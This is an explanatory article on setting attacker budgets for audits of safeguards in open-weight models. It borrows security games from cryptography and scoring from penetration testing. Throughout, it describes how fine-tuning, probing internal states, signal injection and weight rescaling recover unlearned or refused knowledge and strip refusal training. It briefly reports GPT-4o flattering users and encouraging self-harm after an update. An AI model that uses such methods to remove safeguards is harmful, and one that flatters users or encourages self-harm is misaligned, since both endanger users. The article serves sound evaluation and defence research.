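# How to specify attacker budgets when auditing safety mitigations in released open-weight models

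## What a safeguard audit is and why it must state its attacker

Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are AI models whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Before release, developers often build in safeguards, which are changes to a model or its training meant to stop harmful outputs or remove harmful knowledge. A safeguard audit tests whether a safeguard still works when someone tries to defeat it.

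Whether a safeguard holds depends on who is attacking it. A model can refuse every harmful request a tester types and then comply after an hour of retraining. An audit therefore needs a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. The attacker budget is the set of limits the threat model places on the attacker's means.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

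A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can screen requests and answers, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

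The usual controls fail once a model's weights are released. A filter is a separate program that a user running the model at home can leave out. The developer can't monitor use because no traffic passes through its servers. A patch protects only the people who choose to install it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that recalling a model by deleting it from a hosting site deters casual users, but a determined one can find it rehosted elsewhere. The only remaining protection is whatever the developer has built into the weights, which the user can also change. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

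Open-weight models are now capable enough for this to matter. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete software exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The testers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. The comparison is also uneven because Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers and can add protections outside the model.

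### Four kinds of safeguard

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests, such as a request for code to break into a hospital's network.

Unlearning is training a finished model to remove particular data, knowledge or abilities. For example, a developer might use it to stop a chatbot from answering questions about hazardous virology it learned from the web, while preserving its other knowledge of biology.

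Concept erasure applies the same idea to a concept, usually in an image generator. *VisualErase* (2026), for instance, describes attempts to make Stable Diffusion unable to produce Van Gogh's style, Taylor Swift's likeness or nudity. Erasure acts on the process that generates the image, rather than rejecting prompts or screening finished pictures.

Data filtering starts earlier, by leaving harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. They used a list of suspect terms to flag documents. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training set. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those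 it judged harmless. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the training compute.

Filtering training data works better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a smaller model whose makers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It resisted fine-tuning attacks only slightly better than an unfiltered version and was easier to mislead with a few examples in the prompt. They argue that filtering can keep out precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, but does little to prevent a propensity, such as willingness to comply, because a model needs very little information to learn one. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters, and they warn against assuming that the results hold for large ones.

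### Hiding a behaviour and removing the knowledge

Refusal training hides a model's knowledge without removing it, so the model could still write code that it refuses to write. Unlearning and concept erasure are meant to remove the knowledge, but it is often unclear whether they do.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two mechanisms. In avoidance, the edited model steers away from the concept when a prompt names it but keeps the underlying knowledge. In removal, the model loses the ability to produce the concept. After an erasure method called UCE, the concept appeared in 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% when the testers searched mathematically for an input that would bring it back. Gradient ascent, a blunter method, stayed at 0.6% in both tests, but it also damaged the model's ability to produce unrelated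 concepts, which a classifier recognised in only 52.2% of its images, against 75.0% for UCE.

The same gap exists in text models. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked an unlearned model in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model incorrectly answered 2004. A small decoder, trained to read the model's internal state a few layers before the output, produced the correct year, 2005. The researchers trained the decoder on part of the forgotten material and tested it on the rest, so it could not have been repeating answers from its training.

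They also prove that output and internal state can come apart completely. Let S be the secret, R the internal state just before the last layer, Z the next piece of text the model outputs, and C the text so far. Suppose the secret shifts R along one direction, by an average amount μ_S, with Gaussian noise of variance τ² around it. Under the theorem's independence assumptions,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S)  and  I(S; R) ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

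Here I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. N(μ_S) measures how widely the shift varies from secret to secret, and ε measures how strongly the last layer responds to that direction. Only the first bound contains ε, so training that pushes ε to zero makes the secret invisible in the output but does not change the second bound.

It takes little retraining to bring back hidden knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Newer methods have the same weakness. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that 75 training updates on a small sample of forgotten news content brought that content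 back in every previously published method they tested. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that erased objects similarly return in image generators after light retraining.

Recovering a concept does not always prove that the model still had the knowledge, because some attacks supply part of the missing information. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) took internal signals for an erased concept from the original model and injected them into the edited one. After erasure with UCE, cats came back in 76% of test images, compared with none when the researchers injected random signals of the same size. Monet's style did not come back under any of six erasure methods. The researchers caution that the injected signal itself carries information, so the edited model may be using that information to build the cat. A failed injection shows only that the concept did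 not come back with the signal and strength they tried.

For an open-weight release, the practical question is what an attacker can get out of the model, whatever the mechanism. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests existing erasure methods against attackers with several kinds of access. The methods hold up well against text prompts, but when the attacker can see inside the model and feed it optimised inputs, the erased concept returns more than 90% of the time. An audit could therefore fairly describe the concept as erased or not erased, depending on which attacker it assumes.

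### The terms of a fine-tuning attack

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. Developers use it to adapt a model to tasks such as legal drafting, and attackers use it to undo safeguards. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step processes a group of examples, called a batch, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the model's weights slightly.

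For example, in the main attack in *Deep Ignorance*, each batch held 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so a step covered at most 32,768 tokens. The attack used 305 million tokens of biology text, which requires at least 9,300 steps; the paper reports up to 10,000. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors.

An attacker can fine-tune all the weights or use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter instead trains two thin matrices, with about 131,000 numbers in total, and adds their product to the original matrix. This takes far less memory. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attack twice with each method.

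The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the forbidden output. Its meaning depends on how success is judged. For unlearned text, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts a success when the output contains the exact forgotten keyword. For Van Gogh's style, *VisualErase* counts one when a classifier ranks Van Gogh first among 129 styles. The rate also depends on the form of the request. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, supplying the answer's stock opening raised the share of leaked keywords to about 0.9, above the rate for the plain question.

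### Claimed and independently found resistance

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the most resistant on record withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and many fail within dozens.

Part of this gap may come from the units, since one side counts examples and the other counts steps. An attack of 300 steps with 64 examples in each batch shows the model 19,200 examples, so "tens of thousands" and "several hundred" can describe nearly the same run. O'Brien and colleagues compiled the largest attacks in ten earlier papers, which ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. The 3,000-step attack, by Łucki and colleagues, used one example per step. Tamirisa and colleagues stopped at 500 steps but used batches of up to 128,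 which could mean 64,000 examples.

Units explain only part of it. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR to survive tampering, but two later teams found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* look much stronger, with substantial resistance up to the full 10,000 steps, but that figure comes from the team that built them. Even those models failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with a passage containing the answer.

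Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard in a model's weights, and that a defence can only make the job onerous. If the attacker's budget has no limit, every audit will find that the safeguard fails, and the developer will learn nothing. With a limit, the auditor can report how much effort the safeguard withstood, much as cryptographers define security against an attacker with bounded resources. The limit must also be high enough that reaching it would be a burden for a real attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

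### Two other audits with the same name

Much of the literature on "auditing unlearning" concerns privacy. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a company may comply with a request by making its model unlearn that person's records. One kind of audit checks whether the records are gone, and its standard tool is membership inference, in which an outsider queries the model to work out whether a given record was in the training data or whether somebody had it deleted.

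The second kind calls for evidence from the company that deletion took place. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes scoring this by the average drop in the log-probability of each token of an answer from the original model to the unlearned one. The drop should be large for deleted records and close to zero for the rest. Only someone who has both models can compute the score.

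Neither audit involves an attacker who retrains the weights, and passing one provides little evidence about the safety of a public release. Tiwary and colleagues offer a sampler that draws draft answers from the original model and discards any that the score flags. This can work well on a company's server, but anyone who had the files could skip the discarding and read the drafts.

### The parts of an attacker budget

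An audit of a released model has to fix six things:

- Access: what the attacker can see and change, from prompts only to full control of the weights.
- Queries: how many attempts the attacker may make at getting a harmful output.
- Compute: how much processing the attacker can spend on altering and running the model.
- Attack tuning: how many attack configurations the attacker may try before keeping the best.
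- Data and skill: which training examples the attacker has or can collect, and how much expertise.
- Success criterion: which outputs count as harmful, who judges them, and how much general ability the altered model must keep.

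## How cryptography defines an attacker with limited resources

Cryptographers have defined attackers precisely for decades, because someone with unlimited time could break almost any cipher. They describe an attack as a game with fixed rules and limit the resources the attacker can use. Researchers have begun to apply this method to AI models, mostly to study privacy. With some changes, it also applies to attempts to remove a released model's safeguards.

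### What the attacker knows

In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second was that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of key, and everything else, including the algorithm, should count as public knowledge.

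The principle applies especially strongly to an open-weight release. The attacker has the weights, and often a paper explaining how the developer built the safeguard, so an audit that hides the method from its testers tests against a weaker attacker than the real one. Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key, and his third principle was that users must be able to change it easily. A released model has no such key, because the attacker can read everything in the files and the developer can't change copies that have been downloaded.

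### A security game, step by step

A security game has two players. The challenger represents the system under test, and the adversary is any program that tries to break it. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, studied several such games for encryption with a shared secret key. One of them, the left-or-right game, tests whether encrypted messages leak anything about their content:

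1. The challenger picks a secret key at random and sets a secret bit b to 0 or 1.
2. The adversary submits two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts the left one if b is 0 and the right one if b is 1, and returns the result.
3. The adversary can repeat this with new pairs, up to a set number of queries.
4. The adversary guesses b.

The messages must have equal length because a longer message usually produces a longer ciphertext, which would reveal b. A stricter version of the game also lets the adversary ask the challenger to decrypt ciphertexts of its choice, except those it received in step 2, because decrypting them would reveal b as well.

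An adversary that tosses a coin will be right half the time, so the share of correct guesses is a misleading score. Cryptographers use the advantage instead, which compares the adversary's behaviour in the two cases:

Adv(A) = Pr[A answers 1 when b = 1] − Pr[A answers 1 when b = 0].

If an adversary answers 1 in 70% of the games where b is 1 and 45% of those where b is 0, its advantage is 0.25. An adversary that always answers 1 has an advantage of zero.

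### Putting numbers on the limits

Much of cryptographic theory limits the adversary only loosely. A scheme counts as secure if every adversary whose running time grows polynomially with the key length has an advantage that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial. This definition separates sound designs from unsound ones but doesn't tell an engineer how long a key to use.

Concrete security replaces the growth rates with numbers. A scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if no adversary that runs for time t and makes q queries has an advantage above ε. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000) divide the budget further in the full version of their paper, counting running time, the number of encryption queries and the amount of ciphertext the adversary sees, with a separate count for decryption. Running time includes the length of the adversary's program, so a huge table of precomputed answers written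 into the code counts toward the time limit.

Earlier work had left out query limits because a program's running time already limits how many queries it can make. Bellare and colleagues counted queries separately because an attacker usually finds it harder to obtain genuine pairs of messages and ciphertexts than to do more computation on its own hardware.

Their analysis of cipher block chaining (CBC) shows what difference this makes. CBC is a common way to encrypt a long message with a cipher that handles one short block at a time. Even if the cipher itself is perfect, the bound on the adversary's advantage is about

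n² / 2^l,

where n is the number of ciphertext blocks the adversary has seen and l is the block length in bits. DES, then the standard cipher, had 64-bit blocks. After about 8 megabytes of ciphertext (2^20 blocks), the bound is roughly one in 17 million. After 34 gigabytes (2^32 blocks) it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Bellare and colleagues also describe attacks that come within a constant factor of the bound, so the weakness is real. A budget stated only in computing time would miss it.

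### Bits of security

Cryptographers often combine these limits into a single number. If the best attack takes t steps and succeeds with probability ε, the scheme has log₂(t/ε) bits of security. For example, an attack that takes 2^40 steps and succeeds with probability 2^−20 gives t/ε = 2^60, or 60 bits. Trying 2^40 of 2^60 possible keys would succeed with the same probability.

For games that end in a yes-or-no guess, a newer definition squares the advantage, giving log₂(t/ε²). It does so because an attacker with a slight edge over a coin toss has to repeat the attack about 1/ε² times to be confident of the answer. With the same figures, this definition gives 80 bits.

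This scale suits safeguards poorly because it doesn't show which resource limited the attacker, and its unit of work means something different for a neural network. The 17-hour attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2^63 arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token. A safeguard that always fell to an attack of that size would have at most 63 bits of security. That limit is higher than the 56 bits of a DES key, even though the attack took only 17 hours.

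### Security games for unlearning

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) adapts the security game to test whether unlearning has removed particular records. In its unlearning sample inference game, the challenger randomly splits a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the forget and test sets equal in size. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then makes it unlearn the forget set. The adversary receives the unlearned model and a supply of records, either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and has to decide which set they came from.

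The adversary's advantage is the difference between its answers in the two cases, averaged over every possible split. Tu and colleagues define unlearning quality as

Q = 1 − (the largest advantage of any efficient adversary).

Averaging over all splits makes the score fair to the ideal method, which is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set. A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the test set, so it contains no information about which records belong to which. On a single split, an attack could still beat chance if, for example, the forget set happened to contain clearer photographs and the attack treated confident answers as a sign of familiarity. Over all splits, each photograph is in the forget set as often as in the test set, so the error cancels out. Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has exactly zero advantage against retraining.

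Running every split is infeasible, so in practice the evaluation uses two, with the forget and test sets exchanged in the second. Two random splits are unsuitable because, if they overlap, a simple adversary can have an advantage of 1 even against a retrained model.

Tu and colleagues tried the game on a classifier of small photographs, removing 10% of its training data. Retraining scored 0.993 and the best approximate method scored 0.888. A model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.587, which they attribute partly to weak attacks. Their attacks judged one record at a time, and a stronger attack could only lower these scores. The game still improved on the older practice of scoring a method by the attack's raw accuracy, which in one setting narrowly ranked four approximate methods above retraining, the method they are meant to approximate.

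Like the privacy audits described earlier, this game doesn't let the adversary retrain the model, and "efficient" is a limit without a number.

Other researchers have changed the adversary's task or identity. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025), the adversary has to tell an unlearned model from a control model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) treats the company that owns the model as the adversary. The company must prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure and that the record is no longer in the training set. This proof is needed because training can produce identical weights with or without a given record, so inspecting the weights can't show whether the company removed it.

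### A game in which the adversary wants a bad output

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, come closer to what a safeguard audit needs. Their adversary wins if the model produces an unacceptable result. They describe its powers with four labels:

- see_model: the adversary can inspect the trained model.
- inject_learn: it can replace the data in a given round of training.
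- inject_infer: it can choose the context that accompanies the prompt, such as a retrieved document.
- black_box: it can query the model without seeing inside.

The adversary chooses a prompt, the challenger runs the model on it, and a rule φ determines whether the output is acceptable. The adversary's advantage is its success rate minus the model's failure rate without an attack. If a model fails 3% of the time without an attack and 40% of the time under attack, the advantage is 0.37.

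Villa and colleagues also exclude trivial wins. An adversary could train a model on the claim that elephants can fly and then ask it whether elephants can fly, but the false answer would not reveal a weakness.

This exclusion is awkward for open-weight models, because a fine-tuning attacker may win in just this way, by teaching the model the forbidden material and then asking for it. No safeguard can fail if the auditor counts every such win as trivial, but if none count as trivial, even a model that never held any dangerous knowledge fails once somebody teaches it some.

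The rules also have the challenger run the final test on its own copy of the model, which the adversary can't alter even if it can see the weights. An auditor could treat the last round of training as happening after release and let the adversary choose the data. The developer would still choose the training algorithm, though, and the adversary still couldn't edit the weights directly. Villa and colleagues set no numerical limits on compute or queries, and they accept that no program can implement φ. An audit would have to replace φ with a classifier or human graders.

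### A game for a released safeguard

Studies of resistance to tampering have used different attacks, threat models and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) responded with a toolkit for running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

The game below combines parts already described and is not a published standard. The separate resource limits come from Bellare and colleagues, the access to the weights from Villa and colleagues, and the comparison with a retrained model from Tu and colleagues. The condition on general ability comes from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026).

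1. The auditor fixes a budget (c, q, d) for compute, queries and data. The auditor also chooses a score h for harmful performance, with a threshold H, and a score u for general ability, with a tolerance δ.
2. The challenger gives the adversary the weights of the safeguarded model M and a description of the safeguard.
3. The adversary alters M however it likes, using at most c compute and d training examples, and returns a model M′.
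4. The auditor tests M′, allowing at most q attempts at each harmful task. The adversary wins if h(M′) ≥ H and u(M′) ≥ u(M) − δ.
5. The auditor runs the same attack, with the same budget and winning conditions, on M₀. This is a model built in the same way that never learned the harmful material.

The advantage is

Adv(A) = Pr[A wins against M] − Pr[A wins against M₀],

and M is (c, q, d, ε)-secure if no adversary within the budget has an advantage above ε.

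Suppose an attack wins in 18 of 20 runs against an unlearned model M and in 4 of 20 against M₀. The advantage is 0.7, so the unlearning failed to remove much of what the attacker needed. If the attack instead wins 17 of 20 runs against M₀, the advantage falls to 0.05. The unlearning then worked almost as well as never teaching the material, but the attacker still gets a dangerous model nine times out of ten. An audit should therefore report the win rate alongside the advantage.

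The comparison with M₀, the model that never learned the material, is most useful for unlearning. With data filtering, the released model is itself M₀, so its advantage is zero by definition and only the win rate is informative. To measure the filter's effect, the auditor has to compare the released model with an unfiltered one. A model with refusal training still has the knowledge that M₀ lacks, so its advantage will probably be large.

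Training M₀ is expensive, but researchers have done it. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), the model under test stores chosen material, in this case Harry Potter, in a component called a sink, which the developer can switch off. With the sink off, the model relearned Harry Potter during fine-tuning at about the same pace as a model retrained without that material. A standard model that had unlearned Harry Potter after training relearned it within very few steps. The developer would have to leave the sink out of any publicly released files, because a downloader could switch it back on.

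### Measuring time, and a problem with the baseline

The game gives a result at one budget. Rosati and colleagues instead measure how long an attack takes. They define recovery time as the smallest number of training updates after which the model's expected error on the attack data, L, falls to a set level λ:

τ(M; A) = min { t : E[L(M_t)] ≤ λ },

where M_t is the model after t updates. For a family of attacks, the recovery time is that of the fastest one. The count starts after any preparation of the weights, so an auditor who wants to know the full cost has to add the preparation separately.

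That preparation can change the result of a comparison. Attention layers in language models multiply the outputs of two sets of weights. Multiplying one set by a number α and dividing the other by α leaves the model's answers unchanged but changes how fast training moves each set. Rosati and colleagues rescaled two models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way, one strictly filtered and one unfiltered, and trained them on questions about hazardous biology for 293 updates.

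| Model | Rescaling (α) | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | none | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | none | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions. It could also make the unfiltered model look resistant. At α = 1/24, the unfiltered model needed 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy on these questions, up from 125 without rescaling. The filtered model needed 150 without rescaling.

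Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering, but their results support a narrower claim. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on the held-out questions, which better test whether a model has gained usable knowledge. Each model had three runs, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.2 points, so the true gap could be larger or close to zero. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. It used plain gradient descent, and Rosati and colleagues note that other training algorithms need their own analysis.

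The result still affects step 5 of the game, where "the same attack" has to mean the same procedure, including the freedom to rescale each model first. Otherwise the advantage will partly reflect how the developer scaled the weights. An auditor also can't assume that a model without the knowledge will learn it slowly, because Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model that contains no information about the right answers and learns them in a single update.

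### How far the analogy with ciphers holds

Bellare and colleagues use a reduction to bound an adversary's advantage against CBC, showing that anyone who could beat the bound could also break the underlying block cipher. Cryptanalysts have studied the major block ciphers for decades, and the reduction extends confidence in the cipher to CBC. The security of safeguards has not been tied to a well-studied hard problem in this way. Rosati and colleagues cite earlier work of their own with guarantees against particular kinds of training, but those guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack.

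A cipher's designer can also make the attacker's job harder by lengthening the key. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key and adds very little work for the honest user. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable setting to adjust, and the attacker never needs to spend more than it would cost to train an equivalent model without the safeguard.

Encryption separates honest users from attackers by giving the honest users a key. With an open-weight model, however, someone who downloads it to adapt it for legal drafting has the same files as an attacker and needs the same ability to change the weights. A defence that slowed all fine-tuning would hurt both, so a useful defence has to resist harmful training without impeding other training. The attacker controls the whole training process, though, and can disguise harmful training as harmless.

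An auditor can still state limits despite these serious differences. Concrete security was designed to work without growth rates. DES had a fixed key length, and Bellare and colleagues could still work out how much advantage an attacker would gain from a given amount of time and ciphertext. A released model is also a fixed object. The definition in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* suits a released model less well, because it uses a security parameter from cryptography that can grow, and a single set of weights has no such parameter.

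The claim that a model is (c, q, d, ε)-secure is hard for an auditor to support because it covers every adversary within the budget. A cryptographer can support such a claim with a reduction, but an auditor usually has only the attacks somebody has tried. Those attacks can refute the claim if one has an advantage above ε, but they can't establish it. The score of 0.587 that Tu and colleagues recorded for a model that had forgotten nothing shows how much a weak set of attacks can miss.

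Cryptographers partly share this problem, since their trust in block ciphers also rests on a record of failed attacks. But that record covers a few ciphers that the whole field has tried to break, and a new safeguard has no such record.

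## How penetration testing limits and scores an attacker

Little commercial software is proven secure, so organisations hire specialists to try to break it. These testers work under contract, for a limited time, and under rules written in advance. Certification bodies also score how much effort a successful attack takes. Auditors of open-weight models can borrow from both practices, though both are designed for systems that their owners can still repair.

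### What a penetration test is

In a penetration test, the testers imitate real attacks to find ways around the security of an application, system or network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains how to run one in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). The guide divides a test into four phases:

1. Planning: the client and the testers agree on goals and rules. Nobody attacks anything yet.
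2. Discovery: the testers find out which machines respond and what software they run, then look for known flaws in that software.
3. Attack: the testers try to exploit the flaws. A success often gives them access to more of the network, and they return to discovery from there.
4. Reporting: the testers keep records throughout and finish with a report that lists the flaws, rates the risks and recommends fixes.

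A penetration test includes an attack phase, unlike a vulnerability scan, which checks only whether a flaw might be present. A model audit can make the same distinction. Traces of supposedly unlearned knowledge in a model's internal state suggest a weakness, and retraining the model until it answers the forbidden questions confirms it.

### Agreeing on the limits

The client and the testers first write an assessment plan. It states which systems the testers may attack and which are off limits, which techniques they may use, when they may work, how they will handle sensitive data, and what happens if something goes wrong. For example, a company might exclude its payroll database because it can't risk an interruption.

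Some tests also have rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set before a test begins. These address the same topics as the plan and also authorise acts the organisation normally forbids, such as breaking into its computers.

The agreed testing period is called a time box. Scarfone and colleagues use a one-month test as an example, and suggest that testing once a year may be enough, given the cost and the risk of disruption. They acknowledge that real attackers don't have to stop when the period ends.

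The client also decides how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test, they start with roughly what a stranger could find out. In a white-box test, they receive internal documentation and often the source code. A grey-box test falls in between. Scarfone and colleagues describe a similar choice between outsiders and insiders. Testers who play an outsider receive only a range of network addresses and research the rest from public sources. Testers who play an insider, usually an ordinary employee but sometimes an administrator, receive some network access and the information that person would have.

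Many of these limits protect the client and don't reflect what a real attacker would do. A model audit needs few of them, because the testers work on their own copy and can't interrupt anyone's service. Ruling out a technique only because penetration testers often do makes the test attacker needlessly weaker than a real one. The rules on handling data still apply. A successful attack produces a working model without its safeguards, so the rules should specify who may hold that model and when they must delete it.

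Once the weights are public, every attacker has white-box knowledge. The white-box category is too coarse for a model, because an attacker can change the weights as well as read them.

### Imitating known attackers

In an ordinary penetration test, testers choose attacks from their own experience and from databases of known flaws. Threat-led penetration testing starts with intelligence about the groups that threaten a particular organisation, and the testers then imitate those groups' methods. Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 (EU, 2025) describes threat-led testing as a controlled, tailored test of a financial firm's critical live systems.

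The regulation follows TIBER-EU, a framework that explains how authorities, firms, intelligence providers and testers should work together. It comes from the Eurosystem, which is made up of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the euro area. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025), the current version dates from February 2025, when the Eurosystem aligned it with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the financial sector. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that significant institutions must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years.

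For open-weight models, some of this intelligence is already public. Attackers are known to use fine-tuning, for example, so an audit that tries only prompts leaves out a known method of attack. Intelligence about other attackers, such as a well-funded group that works in secret, is much harder to get, and how much money to assume they have is a separate question.

Threat intelligence also goes out of date. When criminals change their methods, a bank can commission a new test and then strengthen its systems. The developer of an open-weight model can't strengthen copies that have already been downloaded, so the audit before release has to include methods that attackers could plausibly adopt later, even if nobody has seen them used yet.

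### Scoring an attack

A company seeking a security certificate for a product can submit it for evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard. The standard's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), explains how to score attack potential, which is a measure of what an attacker needs to succeed. The evaluator rates an attack on five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | What it covers | Points |
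|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; then 3 more for each extra month up to four months (13), and 2 more for each month after that, to a maximum of 19 |
| Expertise | General skill with this type of product and attack | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Information about this particular product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
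| Window of opportunity | How much access the attack needs, and how many samples of the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Hardware and software | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Companies share restricted information under non-disclosure agreements, while only a few individuals know critical information. An attack doesn't count if the window is too short for it to work.

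The total falls into one of five bands. The lowest-scoring attack that succeeds determines how strong an attacker the product can resist.

| Lowest score of a successful attack | Attack potential needed | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

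The manual describes a login that requires a PIN of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case for the defender, the user picks four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, so an attacker who avoids triggering the lock can make about 60 guesses an hour and will need about 42 hours on average. Common Criteria gives this attack 1 point. Its own table appears to give 2 points, one because the attack takes more than a day and one for "easy" access, but the PIN is very weak either way. The terminal's lock accounts for most of the 42 hours. An attacker who could test guesses on a private copy, as anyone can with a downloaded model, would finish almost at once.

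These figures come from the 2022 manual. ISO/IEC also publishes the same methodology as a standard, and *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) replaced the standard's 2022 edition in May 2026. Common Criteria acknowledges that its point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for a particular technology. The responsible standards group has started a project on applying attack potential to deep learning, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Liaison Statement to CCUF* (2026).

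### A cheap attack on a downloaded model

Suppose an attacker experienced in fine-tuning spends four days collecting examples, adapting a publicly available training program and running it on a rented processor to try to remove a model's refusal training. The table below scores this attack in three situations. In the first, the developer has kept the weights private, so the attacker must first obtain them. In the second, the attacker downloads them. In the third, somebody has also published a tool that automates the attack.

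| Factor | Private weights | Downloaded weights | Downloaded weights and a ready-made tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the target | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 (Moderate) | 4 (Basic) | 0 (Basic) |

In the first column, the weights count as critical information and access to them as moderately difficult. The column includes no points for the time or skill needed to break in, so the real score would probably be higher. Publishing the weights removes 15 of the 19 points. The points for knowledge of the target fall to zero because the weights are public, and those for window of opportunity fall to zero because the attacker can make unlimited copies and work on them unobserved. Keeping the safeguard method secret would add points only if the attack depends on knowing the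 method.

Only the time, expertise and equipment an attack requires can still protect the model. If the evaluator counts the rented processor as specialised equipment, the score for the second situation rises from 4 to 8, which is still Basic. If the attack also needs an expert, the score reaches 11. To resist a Moderate attacker, the model would need a safeguard that no attack scoring below 20 can defeat. An attack that takes an expert with specialised equipment three months would reach that score. An attack on a downloaded model that takes two weeks or less cannot score above 19, whatever skill and equipment it requires.

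The scale is also too coarse to compare current safeguards. A five-minute attack and the 17-hour attack in *Deep Ignorance* would both earn no points for running time, so safeguards that differ a hundredfold in the training they withstand could receive the same score. An audit needs a separate, finer measure of compute.

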